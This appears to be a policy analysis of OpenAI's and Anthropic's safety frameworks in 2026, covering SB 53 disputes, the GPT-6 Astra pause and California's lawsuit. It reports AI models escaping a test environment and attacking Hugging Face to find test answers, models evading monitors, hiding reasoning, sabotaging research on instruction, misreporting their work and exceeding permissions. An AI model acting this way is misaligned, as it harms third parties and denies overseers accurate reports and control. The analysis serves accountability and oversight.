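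Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, also found low but nonzero rates of covert behaviour. When testers told the model to sabotage AI research, it did so much better than its predecessors, scoring 0.88 out of 1 compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo warned that such gains may weaken safety arguments based mainly on what a model is unable to do, which was the kind of argument OpenAI was making. But Apollo used short tasks and instructed the model to do harm, so the results do not show that the model would sabotage anything on its own initiative over a long period.

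OpenAI assumed the model was High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked autonomy because it had no evidence otherwise. Under the critics' reading of the framework, OpenAI would have needed to show that the model lacked autonomy or provide other safeguards. Under OpenAI's own reading, its weak tests worked in its favour, since a company without a good test for autonomy is less likely to find evidence of it.

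In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment, some experts questioned whether the company had properly put the same safeguard in place (Fortune, 2026). The incident is a good reason to care about internal safeguards, but it cannot establish what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

### The missing risk tiers

On 28 May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF), this time for regulators. It states that "this FGF is our Frontier AI Framework" under the California law, and it summarises how OpenAI follows the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

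The Midas Project made a new allegation that September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI had promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each kind of risk, but then published system cards for a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any tiers. The omission from all three cards suggests a practice rather than an oversight, even though two of the cards covered versions of the same model.

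OpenAI's promise was looser than this account suggests. OpenAI defined tiers for only three of the four risks. For the fourth, harmful manipulation, it wrote that its approach was still exploratory and that monitoring after release might work better than testing beforehand. It promised to use tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It also did not attach particular safeguards to each tier, although Forlini writes that it did.

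The omission also matters more for some risks than for others, because OpenAI still rated the models under its Preparedness Framework, and readers can translate only some of those ratings into tiers.

| Risk | Nearest rating in the Preparedness Framework | Can readers work out the tier? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | High and Critical, in nearly the same words as tiers 2 and 3 | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | High and Critical, for chemical and biological weapons only | Mostly |
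| Loss of control | Ratings for AI self-improvement, but none for deception or evading oversight | No |
| Harmful manipulation | None | There are no tiers |

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, for example, which corresponds to tier 3. A missing label of this kind makes the card harder to use, but readers lose little information. The omission matters more for loss of control, where tier 2 describes a model that is roughly as good as a human expert at long, complex tasks and can reliably evade monitoring. Whether GPT-6 Astra fits that description is a serious question that readers can't answer from a self-improvement rating.

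OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on alignment, which the company revised six days after publication to explain its tests and their limits more fully. It also covers a model's reasoning about how testers will grade it. This is relevant evidence about loss of control, but OpenAI did not use it to place the model in a tier.

Whether the omission broke the law depends on both OpenAI's governance framework and SB 53. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish "details" of its assessments when a model launches, but does not explicitly promise to publish tiers. SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments made under the framework and of their results. If OpenAI assigned a tier for loss of control, that tier was a result, and a summary without it looks incomplete. If OpenAI assigned none, it would have to explain why assigning one was not appropriate or practicable. It could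 also have published the tiers in another report, but it did not point to one in the reply Forlini quotes.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as "the foundation" of its approach and the newer governance framework as an explanation of how its practices fit regulations. OpenAI (2026) had described the relationship in much the same way when it announced the governance framework, so this account predates the complaint. But it doesn't explain the missing tiers. A document can explain existing practice and still contain promises, and OpenAI had chosen the governance framework as the one that the law requires it to follow.

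### One company interpreting two documents

Because OpenAI has two documents, it can answer a complaint about one by referring to the other. In February, critics cited the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI explained what it had meant by that document. In September, they cited the governance framework, and OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework the foundation. Both answers may be sincere, but critics have to establish which document governs before they can argue about what it requires.

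The arrangement also separates the detailed promises from the legally binding ones. The line about misalignment safeguards has no equivalent in the governance framework, where OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" that keep risk at acceptable levels. A challenge like February's would therefore be harder to win under SB 53, because OpenAI could say that the line belongs to a document that goes beyond its legal duties. The Preparedness Framework would still have some legal force, since the law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is not limited to the official framework. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

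An observer can judge each document separately. The governance framework is the standard for legal compliance from late May 2026, because OpenAI designated it. The Preparedness Framework remains a public promise, and comparing it with OpenAI's releases shows whether the company keeps its word, regardless of what a court might do.

In both cases, OpenAI's explanations are useful evidence of what the company means. But someone checking whether the company kept a promise cannot treat them as decisive about what it promised. If a company can announce the intended meaning of a clause when the clause becomes inconvenient, the clause does little to restrain the company. Such an announcement also works much like an amendment, but without the published justification that SB 53 requires for a material change.

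By early December 2026, California had announced no penalty under SB 53 over either allegation. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November over cybersecurity incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses the company of having "misled and endangered the public". No court has ruled on what the misalignment line required or whether the cards needed tiers.

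OpenAI may already have records that could help with the February dispute, because it promised in the Preparedness Framework to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning. If the group discussed the misalignment line before GPT-5.3-Codex, its records might show whether the people applying the rule had always connected it with autonomy. The attorney general could demand such records in an investigation. They would help show whether OpenAI's explanation was honest, but they wouldn't change what the published line meant to its readers.

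## OpenAI's Critical threshold and the release of GPT-6 Astra

The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about High, the lower of the two thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had promised to stop developing any model that reached the upper threshold, Critical, until it had set stricter safety standards. The promise had no practical effect until the summer of 2026. In July, experimental OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems, and in August OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. It paused some of its work on Astra, continued the rest, and released the model less than four weeks later.

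### What OpenAI promised to do at Critical

Under the second version of the framework, dated 15 April 2025 and then in force, a model could be Critical in cybersecurity in two ways. It could, without human help, find unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them. Or it could devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. In either case, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard".

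Read literally, the word "specified" allows OpenAI to resume work once it has written the standards down, whether or not it has met them. Another passage closes most of this gap by requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risks of a Critical model during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. Under the two passages together, OpenAI must stop until the standards exist and may then develop the model only under adequate safeguards.

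OpenAI listed security practices and possible safeguards for High in the framework but set no standard for Critical. It expected to update the document again before any model reached Critical. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized "sufficiently minimize" as too vague even for High, since the phrase would suit any level of danger. OpenAI also decides for itself when it has done enough. Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

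### The attack on Hugging Face

The first occasion to use the clause may have come before Astra. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and the other a more capable, unreleased model. They were taking a cybersecurity test and were looking for the answers.

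Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that several outside experts thought the models had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had also criticised OpenAI in February, said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" one that met the criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework led to the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether it agreed, but called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review.

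Johnson also pointed out, against the experts' case, that the first definition covers flaws of all severity levels, and that it was unclear whether the ones the models used were serious enough. Breaking into one company is also weak evidence that a model can attack "many" critical systems. The second definition fits the incident better, because the models planned and carried out an attack with no more specific goal than a good test result. But the framework does not define a "hardened" target or a "novel" strategy, so OpenAI could have disputed whether either word applied.

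OpenAI never publicly rated the unreleased model Critical. It later described Astra, which had no part in the attack, as the first model it had designated Critical. If the experts were right, OpenAI's duty to halt began in July and applied to the unreleased model.

### From a partial pause to a public release

OpenAI itself brought up the Critical threshold on 7 August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concluded the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of tests, that it could not rule out Critical for Astra. It introduced stricter security, including isolated test environments and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent. It also paused "internal activities involving Astra that do not yet meet" the new requirements, but let other activities continue. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model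 citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down development" until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave a fuller account. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. It had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it did smaller-scale training and tests. Many other Astra workloads were waiting until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).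 The update that was supposed to come before a Critical model was therefore late or nearly late.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra Critical and judged the model's safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's published view of Astra | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July attack | None | Some frontier training, for two weeks; research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Runs that OpenAI cleared to resume under tighter controls |
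| 7 August | Possibly Critical | Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August | Possibly Critical | The largest planned training run and many Astra workloads | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| 28 August | Possibly Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which restarted |
| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | Preparations for release |

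The evidence for the Critical rating was strong, but not all the results supported it. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and some standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. According to OpenAI, the model built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours, though on a version that lacked some protections, and needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Irregular, which also tested Astra, recorded 86 successes in 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that failure to argue against the Critical label, but it didn't.

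OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with its strongest cyber abilities restricted. The ordinary version completed 2.4 per cent of tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw, while the version for approved security workers completed 92 per cent. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI accepted that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

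OpenAI also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can interrupt a task if the model seems to be exceeding its instructions. But OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The monitor also runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

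OpenAI relied more on Astra's better behaviour. In tests modelled on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

### Whether OpenAI halted

The case against OpenAI starts with the ordinary meaning of halting development, which is stopping it. Some testing has to continue to find out how dangerous a model is, but training counts as development, and OpenAI kept training at a smaller scale.

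OpenAI's timing is also a problem, because the clause calls for a halt until a Critical standard exists, and OpenAI's own account suggests that it did not yet have one in August. On 18 August it wrote that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks. On 1 September it said that it had held back the larger runs "while we established higher bars" for their safety and security. So it had not finished writing the standards on 7 August, and the smaller runs went ahead under the rules that were ready.

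OpenAI can answer that the clause did not yet apply. The duty to halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until 1 September the company knew only that Astra might have reached it. By then it had described the safeguards such a model needed, which had to prevent malicious users from exploiting Astra's abilities and to detect and contain dangerous actions the model took on its own. These are goals more than measurable standards, but the clause does not require numbers.

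The framework's structure also supports OpenAI's position. The passage about safeguards during development would be pointless if development of a Critical model always had to stop. OpenAI had summarised the rule this way long before Astra, writing in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which introduced the second version, that Critical systems "require safeguards that sufficiently minimize associated risks during development". On this view, OpenAI applied the halt to each activity separately, stopping it if it lacked the new protections and resuming it once it had them. The company's safety leaders told reporters that they had followed the procedure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, took a similar view of the pause's purpose, arguing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that pacing development means allowing enough time to reach a reasonable safety bar,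 however long that takes.

OpenAI's defence is weakest on when the duty began. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that rating. By the same practice, it would have treated Astra as Critical from 7 August. It did so for security, applying its strictest controls, but not for the halt.

If the clause applies only once a model is formally designated Critical, it also loses most of its force. A company could suspect that a model was Critical, write its standards while training continued, and designate the model once the standards were ready, without ever having to halt. There is no evidence that OpenAI delayed the designation for this reason, and it was gathering evidence about Astra in the meantime. But the large training run had already resumed by the time OpenAI made the designation.

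The duty is better read as beginning on 7 August, and on that reading a partial pause did not fulfil it. Someone who dates it from 1 September should record no divergence. OpenAI came closer to keeping its separate promise to put safeguards in place before release, because it delayed Astra and added protections that users could see. But OpenAI itself judged whether those protections were sufficient.

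OpenAI wrote that the partial pause still brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this was the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model because of its cyber abilities. The clause probably contributed to this public slowdown, because it gave OpenAI a named threshold to test Astra against and a reason to announce the result before anyone outside could have known it.

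### The model OpenAI cancelled

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users truthfully what it had or hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

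OpenAI's conduct here matched its statement. Four weeks earlier, when it designated Astra, OpenAI had written that its responsibilities required "a willingness to slow down when those protections are not sufficient". When the nearly finished GPT-6.1 Astra failed its safety tests, OpenAI did not ship it. Outsiders can confirm the most important fact, that OpenAI held the release back, since GPT-6.1 Astra never appeared in its products.

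OpenAI gave up sales by not releasing GPT-6.1 Astra, which was days or weeks from launch and was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. The company has not said how much it lost, though the loss may have been brief because it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

Several things besides concern for safety could explain the decision. Customers might have rejected a coding agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions. OpenAI was preparing for an expected public share sale, and another incident like July's would have been badly timed. Several senior safety staff had already left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that more researchers would leave if OpenAI did not pause. California had also begun investigating the company by early September, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney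 general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report.

The agreement holds under any of these explanations because, like divergence, it does not depend on motive. But the explanations matter for predicting what OpenAI will release. If OpenAI withheld the model because customers would have disliked it, it might still release one that was dangerous but pleasant to use.

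The decision is also a single case, and OpenAI has not published the standard that the model failed to meet, so readers cannot check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. This is close to the dishonesty Jain had described in September, but outsiders cannot tell how much had changed without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same tests.

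### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The case concerns conduct before release, particularly the testing that led to the attack on Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it handled experimental models. The state makes its factual claims on "information and belief", and no court had ruled on any of them by early December.

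The state calls OpenAI's assurances about safeguards during development misleading. By the state's account, OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it had appropriate safeguards at every stage, monitored its models robustly, and tested them in environments secure enough to contain them. The state alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its containment was inadequate. It also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" warning signs for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

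OpenAI has publicly acknowledged some of the facts behind these claims, but not the conclusions the state draws from them.

| Subject | What OpenAI has acknowledged | What California alleges |
|---|---|---|
| The July attack | Its models left a test environment and breached Hugging Face | The attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the environment was flawed |
| Monitoring | It concentrated on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run that used tools | OpenAI had assured the public of constant oversight |
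| Safeguards | Those on its public products would have prevented the attack, according to later tests | OpenAI deliberately left such protections off during experiments |

The last row is awkward for OpenAI, which offered the finding about its public products as reassurance. The finding also implies that OpenAI had effective protections and was not using them in the tests that went wrong. There can be good reasons for this, because testers have to remove the training and filters that make a model refuse in order to find out what it can do, and the framework calls for such tests. They then need stronger containment to compensate, and OpenAI's containment failed.

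The monitoring claim will depend on OpenAI's exact words, because "constant oversight" is the state's summary. If OpenAI wrote that it monitored all its experiments, the admission of 18 August contradicts it. If it wrote only that monitoring was an important part of development, the sentence could be true and still give readers too favourable an impression.

California's complaint alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Katz (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, describes this as agents escaping containment more than 80 times, which is a stronger claim. A loss of control could be an escape and an attack on a stranger's website, or it could be an agent briefly exceeding its permissions inside OpenAI. The complaint gives serious examples besides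 Hugging Face, including access to foreign government databases of health information and an attack on OpenAI's own systems. But the total means little without a definition of loss of control and the number of tests OpenAI ran.

The state relies on two California laws. Section 17200 of the Business and Professions Code prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Courts applying it ask whether a statement was likely to deceive the public, so the state need not prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. That test is close to judging a promise by its surface meaning. Section 3494 of the Civil Code covers public nuisances, which are conditions that harm the community at large. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance and wants the court to order the company to end it. The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53, so the case may never settle what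 OpenAI's frameworks required or whether its system cards needed risk tiers.

Wells (2026) reports in *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* that OpenAI responded that it had improved safety since the summer. The changes it announced in August and September support that reply and are relevant to whether the court needs to order anything now, but they do not address the charge that its earlier assurances were misleading. Bonta told reporters that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines".

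### Why development is harder to observe than release

On 3 September anyone with an account could see that Astra was available, and customers soon learned what it would refuse to do. But nobody outside OpenAI could observe a training run stop on 7 August or restart on 28 August, so the dates and categories in the table of pauses above all come from OpenAI.

OpenAI also wrote that it had paused "certain frontier training" and "a significant number of workloads", but did not say what share of the work on Astra these made up. Those phrases could describe a pause of nearly all the work or only a modest part of it. To judge whether the pause amounted to a halt, an outsider would need a dated list of training runs, with the size of each and the security rules that applied to it.

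Companies have some legitimate reasons for withholding such a list. It could help rivals, and details of security measures could help attackers. To avoid helping attackers, OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on Astra's safeguards. An auditor bound to secrecy could examine the full version, but the public would then be relying on the auditor.

A developer may not know what its own models have done, so secrecy is only part of the difficulty. According to the complaint, OpenAI claimed that it learned of the July attack from the victim. If so, for several days even an honest employee could not have given a correct account of the company's conduct. Interviews and internal documents would not have helped, because the people an interviewer would ask did not yet know the relevant facts. The attack was discovered because it reached another company's computers. If an agent broke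 the rules entirely within OpenAI's systems, there would be no outside victim to report it.

Even California, which has the power to demand documents, has struggled to get them. It alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI may have had legal objections to handing over more, and a judge may have to decide what it must produce. If the court orders fuller disclosure, the records could include dated logs of training and monitoring. Those would show how much of Astra's development went ahead in August, and whether OpenAI had written the standard for each run before that run began.

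## Anthropic's pause commitment and its removal

OpenAI's promise to halt development was still in its framework when the company released Astra, so critics could ask whether it had kept the promise. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 and removed it in February 2026. By its own account, it had not yet built a model that required a pause. Anyone who checks Anthropic's later releases against its current policy will find no broken promise to pause, because the 2023 promise is no longer there.

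### The promise of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required tighter security and stronger protection against misuse than the one below. Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

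In the first version, Anthropic (2023) promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to meet the safety requirements for their level. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) and at least every three months. If a test gave a warning and the security for the next level was ready, Anthropic would apply it and continue training. If not, it would stop training and examine the model. If the model proved close to the next level, Anthropic could not resume training until the security was in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to it and consider deleting it. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

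Anthropic also wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It could imagine substantially loosening the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments.

A competent reader would conclude that Anthropic was promising to pause even if nobody else did. Anthropic encouraged that reading in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, which described its protocols as ones "we are unilaterally adopting" and called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. Outside readers understood it the same way. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* summarises the original policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if adequate safeguards were not ready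 in time.

A commenter quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubted that Anthropic would stop and wait until its safety measures were good enough for more powerful models. This was a prediction about conduct, which could be right even if the promise was clear. The promise remained through several revisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version before the company removed the commitment, still describes the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

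### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are now in the second group.

| Subject | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Anthropic will "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | Anthropic recommends strong safeguards to the industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
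| What rivals do | No excuse for a dangerous model | Decides whether Anthropic has promised to delay |
| Harms covered | For example, thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | The most severe, "such as existential threats" |
| Regular publications | Test results, where possible | A report on overall risk every three to six months, and a list of safety goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning roughly one that could dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has a clear lead over every competitor, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards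 are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if one competitor at the same level is careless. Anthropic wrote that no developer had yet paused while careless rivals pressed ahead, but that this was likely enough to prepare for.

The company also made some new promises. Its Risk Reports must cover public models and any internal models that pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic proceeds partly because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, it must explain that reasoning. When the argument plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees its public mission, must both approve the report. Outside experts must review a report on a highly capable model if the public version is heavily redacted. These promises may well give readers more information than the old policy did, but Anthropic can keep all of them while continuing to train a model it considers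 dangerous.

In April Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, says that the company "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even where neither promise applies. This statement is about deliberation and has no trigger, so Anthropic could keep it by considering a pause seriously and deciding to continue. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had always been free to pause and that the April wording only made this clearer. The company did not present the wording as a return to the old commitment.

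### Anthropic's reasons

The company's main argument is that if a careful developer stops while careless competitors continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models or to influence policy. On this argument, the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

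When Anthropic (2026) announced the new version, it added three reasons that came from trying to apply the old one. The old version's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such uncertain evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

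Governments had also become less interested in regulating AI. Some of the safeguards needed at higher levels might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic could have formally kept the promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that any model would comply. It considered this but rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. This counts in its favour, because outsiders would have found a meaningless promise harder to detect than a deleted one.

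The argument about competition is weak because Anthropic already knew about competitors in 2023. It wrote the footnote about other companies' models to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the original policy would have been much less notable if it had applied only when rivals behaved well. By its own account, the company had by 2026 revised its estimates of how soon the promise would become burdensome and how little anyone else would do in response. Those are reasons to regret the promise, but they are less persuasive to someone who valued it because it was supposed to hold even when it was hard to keep.

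### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version and published his own explanation, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky 2026), the day it came out. He writes that the views are his and not the company's. The post is the closest to emic evidence in any of the developer cases, because he explains at length what the rule meant to the people who had to apply it, in their own terms. He had helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025.

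Karnofsky saw the policy mainly as a "forcing function", a public goal that would embarrass the company if it fell short and so make busy teams cooperate. He never saw a voluntary pause as one of its main aims. He thinks the policy worked in one case, protecting Claude against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. That work required many departments to cooperate, and he believes Anthropic would not have achieved as much without something very like the policy. If he is right, the written policy changed Anthropic's conduct well before anyone had to decide whether to pause.

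He also describes a disagreement among staff that outsiders could not have seen. Some thought the ASL-3 security standard required Anthropic to stop even its own skilled engineers, with authorised access, from stealing a model, while others thought it required much less. An interviewer who asked only one group would have heard a confident but incomplete account of the rule.

Karnofsky's most important evidence concerns the higher thresholds, which Anthropic's leaders thought Claude had a reasonable chance of crossing within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a pause that might last years, so declaring that a model had crossed one could do the company great damage. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", or to declare that the safeguards were on track. But he also says, "I don't think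 we have actually made unreasonable calls."

The admission is strong evidence, since it does not flatter the company and he had no obvious need to make it. The denial is weaker evidence. There is no particular reason to doubt his honesty, but people under pressure to reach a conclusion are often poor judges of whether the pressure has affected them, and Anthropic's tests left a good deal to judgement. Two weeks before the new version, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". To compensate, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. An outsider can tell that the decision was close and that a different answer would have been inconvenient, but not whether the decision was right.

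The old policy gave Anthropic a reason to shade its findings, because reporting a high risk could force the company to stop. Karnofsky argues that the new policy removes this pressure, so a Risk Report can describe a high risk frankly. This is plausible, but it relies on the same change the critics object to, which is that such a finding no longer forces the company to stop.

Karnofsky writes that Anthropic had always warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The nearest clause in the 2023 version is much narrower, since it concerns an extreme emergency and consultation with governments. METR's early description of such policies, which Karnofsky quotes, is closer to his account. It suggested letting a company continue if rivals' conduct was unacceptably dangerous, provided the company had exhausted other options and told its staff, its board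 and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

He also predicted that a policy like this one would not lead any leading company to slow its work significantly and unilaterally. OpenAI's partial pause on Astra six months later was perhaps too limited to refute him, but it shows that a company can still have to give something up when it reaches a written threshold.

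### The separate document for California

Anthropic removed the pause commitment less than two months after California's SB 53 took effect. It meets its duties under that law through public documents, including a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and, in a footnote, refers readers to its compliance documents for information about the California law.

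Critics complain that the compliance framework binds Anthropic to less than the scaling policy did. As at OpenAI, the more ambitious promises are in one document and the enforceable ones in another. If the pause commitment had been part of the compliance framework, Anthropic could still have removed it, but until it did, the state could have sued over a failure to pause.

The scaling policy now concentrates on existential threats and similar disasters, whereas the compliance framework must address the much smaller catastrophes that SB 53 covers. The framework can cover more kinds of harm than the policy and still require less drastic action against the worst of them.

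### Mythos and Fable

In 2026, Anthropic released its models somewhat more cautiously than its new policy required. It restricted access to Claude Mythos, and later released a safeguarded model, Fable, to the public. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which came out on 9 November, are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Fable is generally available, with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos.

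The thresholds in the February policy cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but not cyberattacks. To the extent that Anthropic held Mythos back because it could help hackers, the company went further than its thresholds required. A reader who knew the policy would not have predicted the restriction. Harris warned that people's rules are a poor guide to what they will do, though he was usually thinking of conduct that fell short of the rules.

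The restricted release resembles half of the old promise, which allowed Anthropic to delay deployment instead of pausing training. It does not show whether the company would pause training. Limiting who can use a finished model loses some sales, but stopping the next training run could lose Anthropic its place among the leading developers, so only a training pause would test the commitment it removed in February.

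Caution also has commercial uses. Restricting a model can attract customers who want exclusive access, and it reduces the chance of an embarrassing attack. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that critics have long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", which means advertising its products by warning how dangerous they are. In June, days after filing confidentially for a public share sale, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its global peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. That suggestion matches the position it took in February and does not commit Anthropic to anything until the others agree.

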